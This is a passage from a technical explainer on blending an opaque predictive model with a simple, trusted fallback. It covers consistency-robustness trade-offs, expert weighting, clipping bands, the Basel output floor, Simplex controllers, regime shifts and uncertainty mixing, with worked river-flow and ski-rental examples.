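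Suppose an opaque model predicts the length of the season. A skier who follows it completely pays the minimum when it is right, but the cost has no limit when it is wrong. If it predicts a short season and the skier ends up renting for 200 days, the bill is 200 instead of 10.

In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024, revised from a 2018 conference paper), Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina look for rules between these extremes. They divide a rule's loss by the smallest loss possible in hindsight. *Consistency* is the worst ratio when the prediction is exactly right, and *robustness* is the worst ratio whatever the prediction. Lower is better for both.

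The rule has a trust setting, t, between 0 and 1, where a smaller t means more trust. If the skis cost b and the model predicts at least b days, the skier buys at the start of day t × b. If it predicts fewer, the skier waits until the start of day b/t to buy. Fractions of a day round up. The consistency is then at most 1 + t and the robustness at most 1 + 1/t.

With a price of 10 and t = 0.5, the skier buys on day 5 or day 20, and the two guaranteed ratios are 1.5 and 3. If the model correctly predicts a long season, the skier rents for four days and then buys, paying 14 when the minimum is 10. If it predicts a long season but the skier stops on day 5, the cost is still 14, which is 2.8 times the minimum of 5. If it predicts a short season but the skier is still going on day 20, the cost is 29 when the minimum is 10. The guaranteed ratios are slightly higher than the ratios in these examples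 because they hold for any price.

| Trust setting, t | Buy on day (long season predicted) | Buy on day (short season predicted) | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignore the model) | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 40 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 1.1 | 11 |

At t = 0.5, the protection costs the skier 4 when the model correctly predicts a long season and nothing when it correctly predicts a short one. The robust rule limits the harm from a wrong prediction but doesn't remove it, since the worst case is still worse than if the skier had ignored the model.

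Any rule without randomness that has a consistency of 1 + t must have a robustness of at least 1 + 1/t. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) cites *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) among its sources for this limit. Choosing the purchase day at random improves both ratios. At t = 0.5 and a high purchase price, consistency is about 1.27 and robustness about 2.54. These ratios apply to the average cost over the random choice, so a single unlucky season can cost more.

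Even a moderately wrong prediction can cause trouble. The ratio of 2.8 arises when the model predicts ten days and the skier stops on the fifth. Kumar and colleagues also give a limit that rises gradually with the size of the error, a property called smoothness. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) points out that some algorithms in this field lack this property. Without it, a rule may perform well with a perfect prediction but much worse with one that is slightly off.

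### Choosing how much to trust each prediction

The user has to choose t in advance. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) stresses that t can't depend on the prediction's error, because nobody knows the error at the time of the decision. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) proposes comparing rules across the whole range of possible errors instead of only at the two extremes.

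Shen and colleagues replace the single setting with a separate degree of trust for each prediction. Their model gives a probability, v, that the season will last longer than b days. They assume the model is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a probability of 0.9, the season lasts longer than b days about 90 percent of the time.

If the skier rents for k days and then buys, with k less than b, the cost is at most 1 + k/b times the minimum in a long season and 1 + b/k times in a short one. The expected ratio is therefore at most

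1 + v·k/b + (1 − v)·b/k

This is smallest when k = b√((1 − v)/v), where it equals 1 + 2√(v(1 − v)). The skier can instead rent for the full b days before buying, which gives at most 1 + v. The second plan has the lower limit when v is below 0.8, so the skier acts on the prediction only when v is above 0.8.

If skis cost 10 and v = 0.9, the skier buys after 3.3 days and the expected ratio is at most 1.6. If v = 0.99, the skier buys after about one day and the expected ratio is at most 1.2. For any v, the expected ratio is at most 1.8, which is lower than the limit of 2 without a forecast.

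That improvement depends on calibration, which a forecaster can check only on past cases. If conditions change and only half the seasons rated at 0.9 turn out long, the limit on the expected ratio at that rating rises from 1.6 to 2.7. Ignoring the model would have kept the limit at 1.5. In a single season, a skier who stops just after buying might pay four times the minimum.

Shen and colleagues' rule includes a safety margin for this problem. A skier who assumes that the stated probabilities could be wrong by up to 0.1 buys later, after 4.5 days when v = 0.9, and never pays more than about 4.3 times the minimum, whatever the model predicts. The margin makes the average result worse when the model is calibrated. Without it, a prediction that a long season is certain can make the skier buy immediately, and the worst-case cost relative to the minimum again has no limit.

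One test of the method used New York bike-share rides, where a customer can pay by the minute or buy a day pass. With predictions from a small neural network, the method often had the lowest average cost. A second test, on 110,204 hospital admissions, used predicted sepsis risk to decide which patients to examine first. Finely graded probabilities consistently reduced the penalty for delays compared with sorting patients into two groups. Both results describe average performance and give little information about the worst case.

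### Weights that follow the losses

A forecaster who makes many predictions can learn which model to trust as outcomes arrive. The standard method, called exponential weights, multiplies each model's weight after every round by a factor that depends on its latest loss:

**new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)**

The forecaster then rescales the weights to add up to one. The learning rate, η, sets how quickly they respond. For two models that start with equal weights, the opaque model's share is

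w = 1 / (1 + e^(−ηD))

where D is its lead, meaning the simple model's total loss minus its own. With η = 0.5, a lead of 4 gives w = 0.88. AFTER, the method that Qian and colleagues tested against equal weights, belongs to the same family.

The *regret* is the blend's total loss minus that of the better model over the whole period. For N models, its limit is

**regret ≤ ln(N) / η**

This holds for squared errors if every outcome and forecast lies between 0 and 1 and η is at most 0.5. Then, in each round, e^(−η × loss) for the blend is at least the weighted average of the separate models' values. Multiplying these inequalities over all rounds shows that e^(−η × total loss) for the blend is at least the plain average of the N models' values. That average is at least 1/N times the best model's value, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

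With two models and η = 0.5, the regret is at most 1.39, whether the forecaster makes 100 predictions or 100,000. For the logarithmic score, η can be 1, which makes the limit ln N, the figure that Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) give for the classical algorithms. These limits hold however the outcomes arise, even if someone chooses them to make the forecaster do badly.

But the guarantee compares the blend with whichever model is better over the *whole* period, which makes it weak after a regime shift. Suppose the opaque model's total loss is 20 units lower than the simple model's. With η = 0.5, its weight is e^10, or about 22,000, times the simple model's. If conditions change and the opaque model becomes the worse one, it has to accumulate 20 more units of loss than the simple model before the weights are equal again, and until then the blend mostly follows it. At that point the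 two models have the same total loss, so the guarantee can hold even though the blend has relied on the wrong model since the change.

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) addresses this with an algorithm called *fixed share*. In one version, the forecaster takes a small part of every model's weight after each round and divides it equally among them all. If the shared part is 1 percent and there are two models, neither can fall below 0.5 percent of the total weight. The opaque model's weight is then at most 199 times the simple model's. To catch up, the simple model has to outperform the opaque one by at most ln(199)/0.5, or about 11 units, even if the opaque model's earlier lead was 200. If the opaque model loses by one unit in every round, the weights cross after nine rounds, because the sharing continues during the recovery.

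Sharing 1 percent raises the limit on regret when nothing changes, adding about 10 units to the original 1.39 over 1,000 rounds. But it also guarantees that the blend's total loss is at most 22 units above that of someone who used the better model in each period and knew exactly when to switch once.

The best sharing rate depends on how often conditions change, which the forecaster rarely knows. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, gives a way to set it automatically. The extra loss from not knowing the best rate is the same as for estimating the probability of a biased coin from its tosses. However, the method needs more memory as the number of rounds grows.

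These rules have two weaknesses in flood forecasting. River flow has no fixed maximum, so the forecaster has to assume a maximum to put errors on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assumed maximum is high, ordinary errors become tiny and the weights hardly change. The rules also adjust the weights only after outcomes are known, so they can't protect against the first bad forecast after a change. A gate driven by a deviation signal can act before the outcome is known, but it needs a signal that predicts errors.

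### A band around the simple forecast

*Clipping* limits each forecast separately. The forecaster uses the opaque model's prediction if it is within a distance d of the simple model's, and otherwise moves it to the nearest value within that distance. If the simple model predicts 100 and d = 20, an opaque model's prediction of 115 stays at 115, and a prediction of 300 becomes 120.

**|final error| ≤ |simple model's error| + d**

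This holds in every case, including the first one after a regime shift, and it needs no track record. The final forecast also never falls outside the range between the two models' forecasts, so its error is at most the larger of their errors. If the true value lies inside the band, clipping never increases the error.

Clipping can cost very little in ordinary conditions. In the first section's example, with error variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.25, the gap between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, bands of different widths have these effects:

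| Half-width of band, d | Forecasts changed | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (simple model only) | 100% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 32% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 13% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 5% | 1.00 |
| No band | 0% | 1.00 |

A band of two standard deviations sacrifices almost no accuracy here. A fixed blend weight can't cap the error in the same way, because the blend keeps a fixed share of the opaque model's error, however large that error is.

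The band does more harm if the opaque model is most useful when it disagrees strongly with the simple one. Suppose HBV, which underestimated most of Norway's flood peaks, predicts 100 and a neural network predicts 170 for a river that reaches 180. A band that keeps the final forecast within 20 of HBV's limits it to 120, so the error is 60 instead of 10. The guarantee still holds, since HBV alone would have missed by 80, but it does little for people who needed a warning. A flood service could use a one-sided band that lets the network raise HBV's forecast freely but lower it only a little. That would protect against missed floods but cause more false alarms.

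### The output floor for banks

Bank regulation has a one-sided limit of this kind. Regulators require banks to hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. A bank can calculate the total with standard weights from the rulebook or, with its supervisor's approval, with its own internal models. Under the final version of Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, a bank that uses internal models must apply the *output floor*:

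**risk-weighted assets = the larger of the bank's own figure and 72.5% of the standardised figure**

*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) works through an example of the Basel floor. A bank's own figure is 76 and the standardised one is 140, so the floor is 101.5, or 72.5 percent of the standardised figure. If the capital requirement is 8 percent, the bank must hold 8.12. It would have to hold 6.08 under its own figure alone and 11.2 under the full standardised figure. Internal models can reduce the requirement by at most 27.5 percent from the standardised level. The floor applies to the bank's total, so a very low figure for one type of risk can pass if the others are high enough.

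The Basel Committee, the supervisors who set the standards, wanted to restore confidence in these calculations and make banks easier to compare, according to its summary *Basel III* (2017). In a 2013 study, it had asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. The results would have put 22 of them within one percentage point of a 10 percent capital ratio, but outliers could differ by two points in either direction. Because the loans were identical, some of that variation came from modelling choices. Unlike river forecasters, banks also have a reason to prefer low estimates, which let them hold less capital.

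Critics argue that the standard weights are crude. Arnal and Lannoo, who defend the floor, accept that those weights can overstate some risks and understate others. A bank with unusually safe loans may have to hold capital against risks it doesn't have. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) puts the average increase in EU banks' risk charges at 8 percent by 2033. Arnal and Lannoo think the effect on capital is small for the sector as a whole, and they find no evidence that capital requirements have restricted lending in the euro area.

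Another objection to the floor is that supervisors can fix the models directly. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank reviewed banks' internal models, made more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. A deputy at France's bank supervisor argues that this review and later repairs have already dealt with the variation (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). Arnal and Lannoo reply that material variation persisted after the review. The 2013 study can't settle the dispute because it predates the review. Even a good review examines models under known conditions, and the floor also covers errors that reviewers missed.

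As of October 2025, the floor and the revised credit and operational risk standards were in effect in around 80 percent of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions (Basel Committee, 2025). The EU is raising the floor in steps, from 55 percent in 2026 to 72.5 percent in 2030. At 55 percent, the example bank's floor would be 77, barely above its own figure of 76. Some temporary reliefs for mortgages and unrated companies run until the end of 2032.

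The EU may soften its output floor before it takes full effect. French supervisors want permanent changes, while Finnish and Dutch supervisors resist them (Wilkes, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, 2026). The European Commission plans to make proposals on the floor and its temporary reliefs (Arthur Cox, *Commission Communication on the Competitiveness of the Banking Sector*). Euronews expects legislation in the first quarter of 2027 (*EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment*, 2026). Making the reliefs permanent would cut requirements by 2033 more than any other option under discussion, according to Walker (*Rewriting the output floor*, 2026).

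Britain will introduce the floor in January 2027 and phase it in by 2030, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*. A US proposal from March 2026 would instead remove most internal models for credit and operational risk, so a general floor would have little left to limit.

The floor only keeps capital from falling far below the standardised requirement. If the standard weights understate a risk, a floor set at 72.5 percent of that requirement understates it even more.

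### Switching to a verified controller

Control engineers often have a complex controller that performs well and a simple one that they can prove safe. In 2001 Lui Sha published a way to use both, now called the *Simplex architecture*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as keeping the simple controller's safety while gaining the complex one's features.

Engineers work out the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the system to safety. The complex controller runs in normal conditions. At regular intervals, a small program checks whether anything the complex controller does could take the system out of the region before the next check. If so, the simple controller takes over while recovery is still possible.

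An opaque model might decide how much water to release from a reservoir above a town, with fully opening the gates as the simple fallback. Suppose the worst storm brings in 500 cubic metres a second for 24 hours, and the gates can safely release 300. If the gates open immediately, the reservoir still needs room for the remaining 200 a second, which adds up to 17.3 million cubic metres over the day.

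If the program checks every six hours, the opaque controller might keep the gates shut for the storm's first six hours. The reservoir would then take in 10.8 million cubic metres before the fallback starts and another 13.0 million afterwards. The program must therefore open the gates whenever the free space drops below 23.8 million cubic metres. Hourly checks would lower that threshold to 18.4 million.

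The guarantee doesn't depend on understanding the opaque controller, because the calculation already assumes it does the worst thing possible. The rule also leaves the opaque controller in full control while there is enough room, so the blend weight in effect drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold. The drawback in ordinary conditions is that some space stays empty when a good opaque controller might have filled it safely and saved the water for a dry summer.

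Most forecasts don't have such a clear switching point. A program can measure the free space in a reservoir, but it can't check a forecast of next week's flow until next week. Simplex is therefore easier to apply to the decision based on a forecast than to the forecast itself, provided some action is safe whichever model is right.

The proof of safety also depends on a model of the physical system. If a storm brings 600 cubic metres a second instead of 500, the reservoir needs 25.9 million cubic metres of free space even if the gates open immediately, but the program would have let the opaque controller continue with only 23.8 million.

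## How a change of regime breaks a fitted weight

A weight fitted to past errors stays right only while the models keep making the same kind of errors. In the earlier example, the simple model has an error variance of 4, the opaque one has 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, so the best weight on the opaque model is 0.875. Suppose conditions change and both models start to forecast too low, the opaque one by 3 on average and the simple one by 1, while the random part of their errors stays the same.

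A bias adds its square to a model's mean squared error, which rises from 1 to 10 for the opaque model and from 4 to 5 for the simple one. The average product of the two errors rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 3.5. With these values in place of the variances and covariance, the Bates–Granger formula gives the opaque model a new best weight of (5 − 3.5)/(10 + 5 − 7) = 0.19.

| Weight on the opaque model | Squared error before | Squared error after |
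|---|---|---|
| 0.875 (old best) | 0.94 | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.19 (new best) | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 0 (simple model alone) | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The old weight now does worse than both equal weights and the simple model alone. If one model had become biased upward and the other downward, the biases would partly cancel, and the best blend would have an error of 2.2.

### Allowing for a shift in advance

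Suppose the next case has a probability p of coming after the shift. The expected squared errors are then 1 + 9p for the opaque model and 4 + p for the simple one, and the expected product is 0.5 + 3p. The formula becomes

**w = (3.5 − 2p) / (4 + 4p)**

This gives 0.75 at p = 0.1 and 0.6 at p = 0.25. Moving from 0.875 to 0.75 adds little error in calm conditions, but its benefit is also small. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 1.69 with the old weight and 1.63 with the hedged one. A forecaster who recognized the shift at once and changed the weight would average 1.32, so noticing a shift reduces error far more here than hedging against it.

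The answer also depends on how badly the opaque model fails. If its bias after the shift is B instead of 3, the best weight is (3.5 − p(B − 1))/(4 + p(B − 1)²):

| Chance of a shift | w if B = 3 | w if B = 6 | w if B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

A forecaster can't estimate p or B from calm-period data. If a river has gone 20 years without a shift, the yearly chance of one could still be 14 percent, because a river with that chance would go 20 years without a shift about one time in 20. At 14 percent, the best weight is 0.71 if B is 3 and 0.15 if B is 10. Hourly measurements from the same 20 years would give more precise estimates of the error variances but would hardly narrow this range. The forecaster has to get p and B from elsewhere, such as rivers that have been through a shift or physical reasoning about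 what could change.

### Weights fitted only to calm periods

A model that forecasts better in ordinary years can forecast worse in a crisis. *Dynamic Prediction Pools* (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2014) compared two models of the US economy over 1992–2011, one of which included stress in financial markets. That model forecast better in periods of financial distress and less well in tranquil ones. A weight fitted only to the tranquil years before a crisis would therefore have favored the model without financial stress, which forecast worse once the crisis began.

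A forecaster can spot this problem by counting the harsh cases in the record and scoring the models on them separately. If there are any, the forecaster can correct for the problem by giving them more influence when fitting the weight. In the running example, giving post-shift cases a quarter of the total influence lowers the weight to 0.6. This raises the error in calm conditions by about a third and makes the weight depend heavily on a few unusual events.

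Randomly chosen test cases won't expose the problem, because they come from the same conditions as the training data. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) recommends holding out a whole period, hospital or region instead. The choice of split can change which model looks best. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, found that the wrong kind of split greatly changed the models' ranking on two datasets where the real task was to predict for unseen groups.

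### Windows and discounting

The obvious response to a change of regime is to fit the weight only to a window of recent cases. The formula above still applies, with p as the share of cases in the window that came after the shift. Ignoring noise, the weight falls to one half after 38 new cases with a window of 100, and after 8 with a window of 20. But when conditions are stable, the weight's standard error is about 0.11 with the shorter window, compared with 0.05 with the longer one. *From Many Models, One* (2025) calls the choice of window length the key practical issue with rolling weights.

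The right window length also depends on the method. In the simulation where Qian and colleagues changed the rules, a 20-step window helped AFTER but badly hurt regression, which has more to estimate. With a 40-step window, AFTER beat equal weights by only about 1 percent, but regression trailed them by only 6 percent.

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) works out the trade-off between outdated data and noise when comparing two models. If the opaque model's true advantage changes by at most Δ per period, an estimate from the last k periods can be out of date by up to (k − 1)Δ, while its noise is proportional to 1/√k. The best k is proportional to Δ^(−2/3). If the drift is eight times slower, the best k is only four times larger, and the error in the estimated advantage halves.

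Since Δ is unknown, the method uses the data to choose the window. For each window length, it compares the average advantage over that window with the average over every shorter one, and treats any difference beyond what noise can explain as bias from old data. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise. After a clean break, this does nearly as well as knowing the date of the break. The theory requires losses that are bounded or at least rarely extreme, which fits floods poorly, and the method still needs enough new outcomes to distinguish a change from noise.

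Discounting multiplies the influence of every old case by a constant factor below one at each step, much as evolutionary credibility does for a drifting risk. A factor of 0.98 gives a weight about as stable as a 100-case window. After the shift in the example, discounting brings the weight to one half in 24 cases, compared with 38 for the window, because the newest cases count most. Later the window does better, because after 100 new cases it has dropped all the old ones, while the discounted record still gives them 13 percent of the influence.

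With either method, the memory is too long if the latest errors keep falling on one side of the window's average. A weight that swings widely while conditions look the same suggests that the memory is too short.

### Bayesian weights that move

Ordinary Bayesian model averaging adapts slowly because it accumulates evidence over the whole record, as *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) points out. One remedy is a forgetting factor, a number below 1. In the version that the review *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* describes, the analyst divides the variance of the previous estimate by this factor before adding new data. With daily updates and a factor of 0.99, each division raises the variance by about 1 percent, so new data continue to influence the estimate.

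Another approach treats the weights as hidden quantities that drift over time. Del Negro and colleagues did this with their two economic models, and their real-time forecasts were better than those from Bayesian model averaging, fixed weights or equal weights.

Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, offer a recent version. Each model has a hidden score, and the scores determine the weights. The computer keeps 1,000 guesses, called particles, at the full set of scores. At every step it does the following:

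1. Move each guess according to an equation with a random part.
2. When the outcome arrives, give more influence to the guesses whose blends made that outcome likely.
3. If a few guesses dominate, replace the set with copies drawn mostly from the successful ones.
4. Average the weights over all the guesses.

The method also includes a term for diversity, which can raise the score of a model whose forecasts differ from the others. The test combined five models on monthly oil prices from 1992 to 2024. The table gives root mean squared errors.

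| Method | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.24 | 4.37 | 6.41 |
| Bayesian averaging, full history | 2.24 | 4.73 | 6.41 |
| Bayesian averaging, last 24 months | 2.15 | 4.22 | 6.27 |
| Drifting weights | 1.51 | 3.40 | 5.22 |
| Drifting weights with diversity | 1.34 | 3.03 | 4.68 |

Shortening the memory of ordinary Bayesian averaging improved forecasts by 2 to 11 percent. The much larger gains from drifting weights may be overstated, because the printed algorithm updates the weights with each month's price before it computes that month's forecast. If the code ran in that order, each forecast used the price it was supposed to predict. *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (2026) reports a more typical result, in which weights based on recent performance brought only incremental improvements over fixed ones.

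The drifting weights also did worst during the price collapse of 2008–09, when a forecaster would have needed them most. Their point forecasts got worse relative to a forecast of no change, especially at three and six months. At one month, equal weights and ordinary Bayesian averaging improved, because two of the five models had forecast the fall. The drifting method's 95 percent intervals still contained the actual price.

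### When both models fail together

Two models that share training data, gauges or weather forecasts can go wrong in the same direction. In the running example, both forecasts become too low and the blend's bias is 1 + 2w, which no weight between 0 and 1 can bring below 1. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* that if every forecast misses by the same extra amount, any blend whose weights sum to one misses by that extra amount too.

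The models' forecasts may stay close together throughout, so the forecaster can look for the shift in a run of blended-forecast errors on one side of zero. The remedy is to correct the forecast's level by adding the average of the last ten errors. If all ten came after the shift, this removes the bias and cuts the squared error at the old weight from 8.5 to about 1.03. The best possible reweighting only cuts it to 4.7. When nothing has shifted, the correction adds noise and raises the error by about 10 percent.

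The loss in accuracy can be much larger than that. Kim and colleagues tried a correction of this type on the day-ahead electricity forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones. The correction cut the squared error in six zones, by more than 70 percent in Hungary, but raised it by 23 percent in Denmark, where the published forecast was already the most accurate.

A correction fitted to the past can also fail when conditions change. Liu and Vasnev simulated a break after which errors carried over less from one period to the next. Adding half of the last error to the forecast then did 11 percent worse than the plain average. Estimating the fraction from past errors, instead of fixing it at half, did 21 percent worse overall and 35 percent worse in the first 12 periods. When errors began to carry over more, both corrections cut the error by more than a third.

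### Confident extrapolation

An opaque model will usually return a forecast for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. A random forest, which averages the outcomes of training cases, can't forecast a flow above the highest it was trained on. For such inputs, a neural network's forecasts may level off or keep climbing, and its past accuracy doesn't show which.

The uncertainty estimate attached to such a forecast may not help. Kim and colleagues tested Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained forecasting model, on seven standard datasets. On all seven, its 80 percent intervals contained the outcome less than 80 percent of the time. Intervals that widened after each miss and narrowed after each hit were better calibrated on six of the seven. But they were also wider than the model's own, and they widen only after a miss.

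A deviation signal can give warning before the outcome is known, and a gate can then hand the case to the simple model. False alarms increase the error, however. If the gate gives one case in ten to the simple model and the opaque model would have been fine on all of them, the average error in the example rises from 0.94 to 1.24. This protection matters more for some opaque models than for others. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) cites evidence that basic feed-forward networks stay fairly accurate on later data, while methods that look up similar past cases get much worse.

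### Do simple models degrade less?

Lin and colleagues prove a case in which they do. A flexible model learns a straight-line relationship plus a curve, and a linear model learns only the line. The line holds everywhere but the curve may not. Let g be the amount by which the curve lowered the squared error in the old conditions, and let A be the share of it that survives in the new ones. Then

**flexible model's error − linear model's error = g × (1 − 2A)**

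The linear model does better when less than half of the curve remains. With g = 2 and A = 0.4, the flexible model is worse by 0.4. The curve still points in the right direction, but the flexible model applies it at full strength and overshoots. If the curve has reversed, with A = −0.5, the flexible model is worse by 4. Estimation error in the flexible model raises the break-even point above one half.

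The proof assumes that the input distribution stays the same and only the curve changes. The linear model is not protected if the straight-line part changes, and leaving out the curve is a mistake if it is a stable law.

A rigid structure helps when it encodes something that remains true. Rain still has to end up in the soil, the groundwater, the river or the air even when a storm is twice as heavy as any on record, and a model built around that balance keeps the constraint. Rigidity causes errors when the structure can't represent the new situation. If a town paves half a catchment, a model with its old soil settings will still calculate that the ground absorbs rain that now runs straight into the river.

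One sign of such a broken assumption is an error that grows with the variable concerned, as the shortfall here grows with rainfall. People can read the model, so they can change the soil setting directly, but they need data from new storms to tune it. Until then, the fallback is wrong as well. A flexible model retrained on the same storms might adapt better if there are enough of them.

A model that degrades less can also still be the worse model afterwards. In the running example, the simple model ends up with an error of 5, and the opaque model does worse than that only if it acquires a bias of more than 2. A bias of 1.5 would more than triple the opaque model's error but still leave it more accurate than the simple model. Some apparent stability is also worthless. In tests on synthetic signals, *TimeSynth* (2026) found that linear models' frequency errors looked steady under shift because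 the models had collapsed to a simple oscillation or an overall average.

### Disagreement as an alarm

The gap between two forecasts is appealing as an alarm because it can be measured before outcomes are known. In the example, the gap averages 0 before the shift and 2 after it, with a standard deviation of 2 both times. If the probability of a shift was 10 percent beforehand, a single gap of 4 in that direction raises the probability to about 33 percent. Over 20 cases, an average gap of 2 would be more than four standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that something has changed.

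Disagreement between two models doesn't show which one changed. When a network forecasts far more water than a soil model, it may be correctly predicting a flood, or it may be extrapolating badly. Luo and colleagues' diversity term has the same limitation. It measures each model's share of the total disagreement, and with two models each share is always one half, so the term can't favor either.

Agreement between the two models doesn't prove that the blend is safe to use. If both models acquire a bias of 3, the gap between their predictions stays the same, but the blend's error rises from 0.94 to 9.94.

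A large gap between the two models might also come from one strange day. *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* notes that methods for telling an outlier from a lasting change usually rely on arbitrary assumptions about how stable the environment is. A forecaster can respond to a large gap by checking the inputs and widening the stated uncertainty, but needs evidence about which model is wrong before changing the weight.

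### Outcomes that arrive late or change

Each case forecast at the old weight after the shift has a loss 3.8 higher than one forecast at the best new weight. This extra loss lasts longer when outcomes arrive late. Kim and colleagues tested a weighting rule on exchange-rate forecasts made 96 steps ahead. The rule started from equal weights, so it kept half its weight on a harmful correction until the first outcomes arrived at step 96, and the blended forecast ended up 5.8 percent worse than the uncorrected one. Setting the starting weights on held-out data removed this shortfall but used up at least 296 past cases.

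Delayed outcomes also cause trouble when a model keeps learning, because by the time they arrive, the scores describe an earlier version of the model. When Kim and colleagues added a fast-learning component, the blend did worse than all of its members on one dataset. Slowing the updates fixed this but made adaptation somewhat slower.

The recorded outcomes can also change. European grid operators publish a provisional figure for electricity use within an hour and a settled one up to three months later. The two differ by an average of 0.6 percent in Hungary and 9.4 percent in Italy. Kim and colleagues tested a combination that had learned from provisional figures. It improved predictions in all seven zones when they scored it on provisional figures, but in only four when they scored it on settled ones. In Italy, a 10 percent improvement became a 6 percent loss.

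Comparing the two versions for past days would reveal the risk. Learning from settled figures restored the gains in all seven zones, even with a 30-day delay, although the delay reduced the improvement by 6 to 18 percentage points in three of them. With a 90-day delay, four years of data were not enough to run the method.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts lead people to act, and the action changes the result. Suppose the opaque model forecasts a peak of 180, the simple one forecasts 120, and the river would have reached 180 if no one had acted. The dam's operators see the higher forecast and empty part of the reservoir in time, so the river peaks at 130. The record then shows an error of 50 for the opaque model, even though it was right, and only 10 for the simple one. A weight fitted to that record shifts toward the simple model, which makes the next warning weaker.

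Acting on a forecast can also make the outcome worse. Intensive care had kept the death rate low among asthmatics with pneumonia, so the pneumonia models rated them low risk. If hospitals had relied on the models and sent these patients home without that care, more of them would have died.

If acting on a forecast changes the outcome, the model's errors will differ between cases where people acted on it and similar cases where they didn't. Checking for this difference requires a record of the actions. The forecaster can then estimate what would have happened without them, for example by adding the released water back into the river's flow. That estimate needs its own model, often the simple one under comparison, so its errors can bias the comparison. Ignoring the forecast in a random share of cases would give a cleaner comparison, which is reasonable for a shop's demand forecasts but not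 for flood warnings.

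## Controlled experiments on shifted data

Computer scientists can study a change of regime by training models on one set of data and testing them on another that differs in a known way. The second set might contain blurred photographs, patients from a different ward or records from a later year. They know the right answers in both sets, so they can measure how much a weighting method helps after the change and how much it hurts when nothing changes. Four methods from 2026 show the main options. TrustMix and the Robust Satisficing Ensemble need no outcomes from the new conditions, while the other two learn from some of those outcomes.

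### Reducing trust as inputs become unusual

TrustMix, which Ziomek and colleagues designed for networks that are already trained, lowers the weight on an opaque model as its inputs move away from the training data. For each input x, it mixes two probability distributions:

**forecast = w(x) × network's distribution + (1 − w(x)) × fallback distribution**

The weight depends on a deviation signal, D(x):

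w(x) = 1 / (1 + e^g(D(x)))

Here g is a tiny neural network whose connection weights are all positive, so its output can't fall as D rises. This forces w toward zero for extreme inputs, whatever data the user fits g on.

Ziomek and colleagues mostly use the Mahalanobis distance as the signal. The main network turns each input into a list of internal numbers, called features, and the distance measures how far these lie from their average on the training data, allowing for how much they normally vary. The default fallback is a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the network's predictions on that data. A user with better information can supply another distribution.

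Suppose the network forecasts a river flow of 180 with a standard deviation of 10, the fallback forecasts 100 with a standard deviation of 40, and w is 0.5. The blended forecast is 140. Its variance is 0.5 × 10² + 0.5 × 40² + 0.25 × 80² = 2,450, which gives a standard deviation of about 49. The last term comes from the gap between the two forecasts, so the blend is less certain than either forecast when they disagree strongly.

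The method needs only ordinary validation data, because such data include some mildly unusual cases. If the network does worse on those, its fitted weight falls as the signal rises. Ziomek and colleagues checked this by removing the validation cases with the largest deviations. Performance on shifted data typically fell much more than when they removed the same number at random. The method therefore extrapolates the weight for a very unusual input from mildly unusual ones.

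### Results on shifted data

The main measure was the *negative log-likelihood*, which is the logarithmic score from the first section under another name. For a bell-curve forecast with standard deviation σ, it equals

0.92 + ln(σ) + (error/σ)²/2

A forecast that misses by 4 scores 8.92 if its stated standard deviation was 1, but 2.81 if it was 4. Scores for continuous quantities can be negative, and only differences between scores on the same data are meaningful.

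The table gives scores on shifted data, where lower is better. Scores in the first four rows are medians over repeated training runs, and the ImageNet scores are averages. The best-rival column shows the lowest score among the other methods for adjusting the network's stated uncertainty.

| Shifted data | Network alone | Best rival | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs of faces | 8.36 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
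| Weather at new stations and times | 1.64 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Ship engine power in unusual operation | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Hotel reviews, after training on product reviews | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Corrupted ImageNet pictures, vision transformer | 3.25 | 3.24 | 3.28 |
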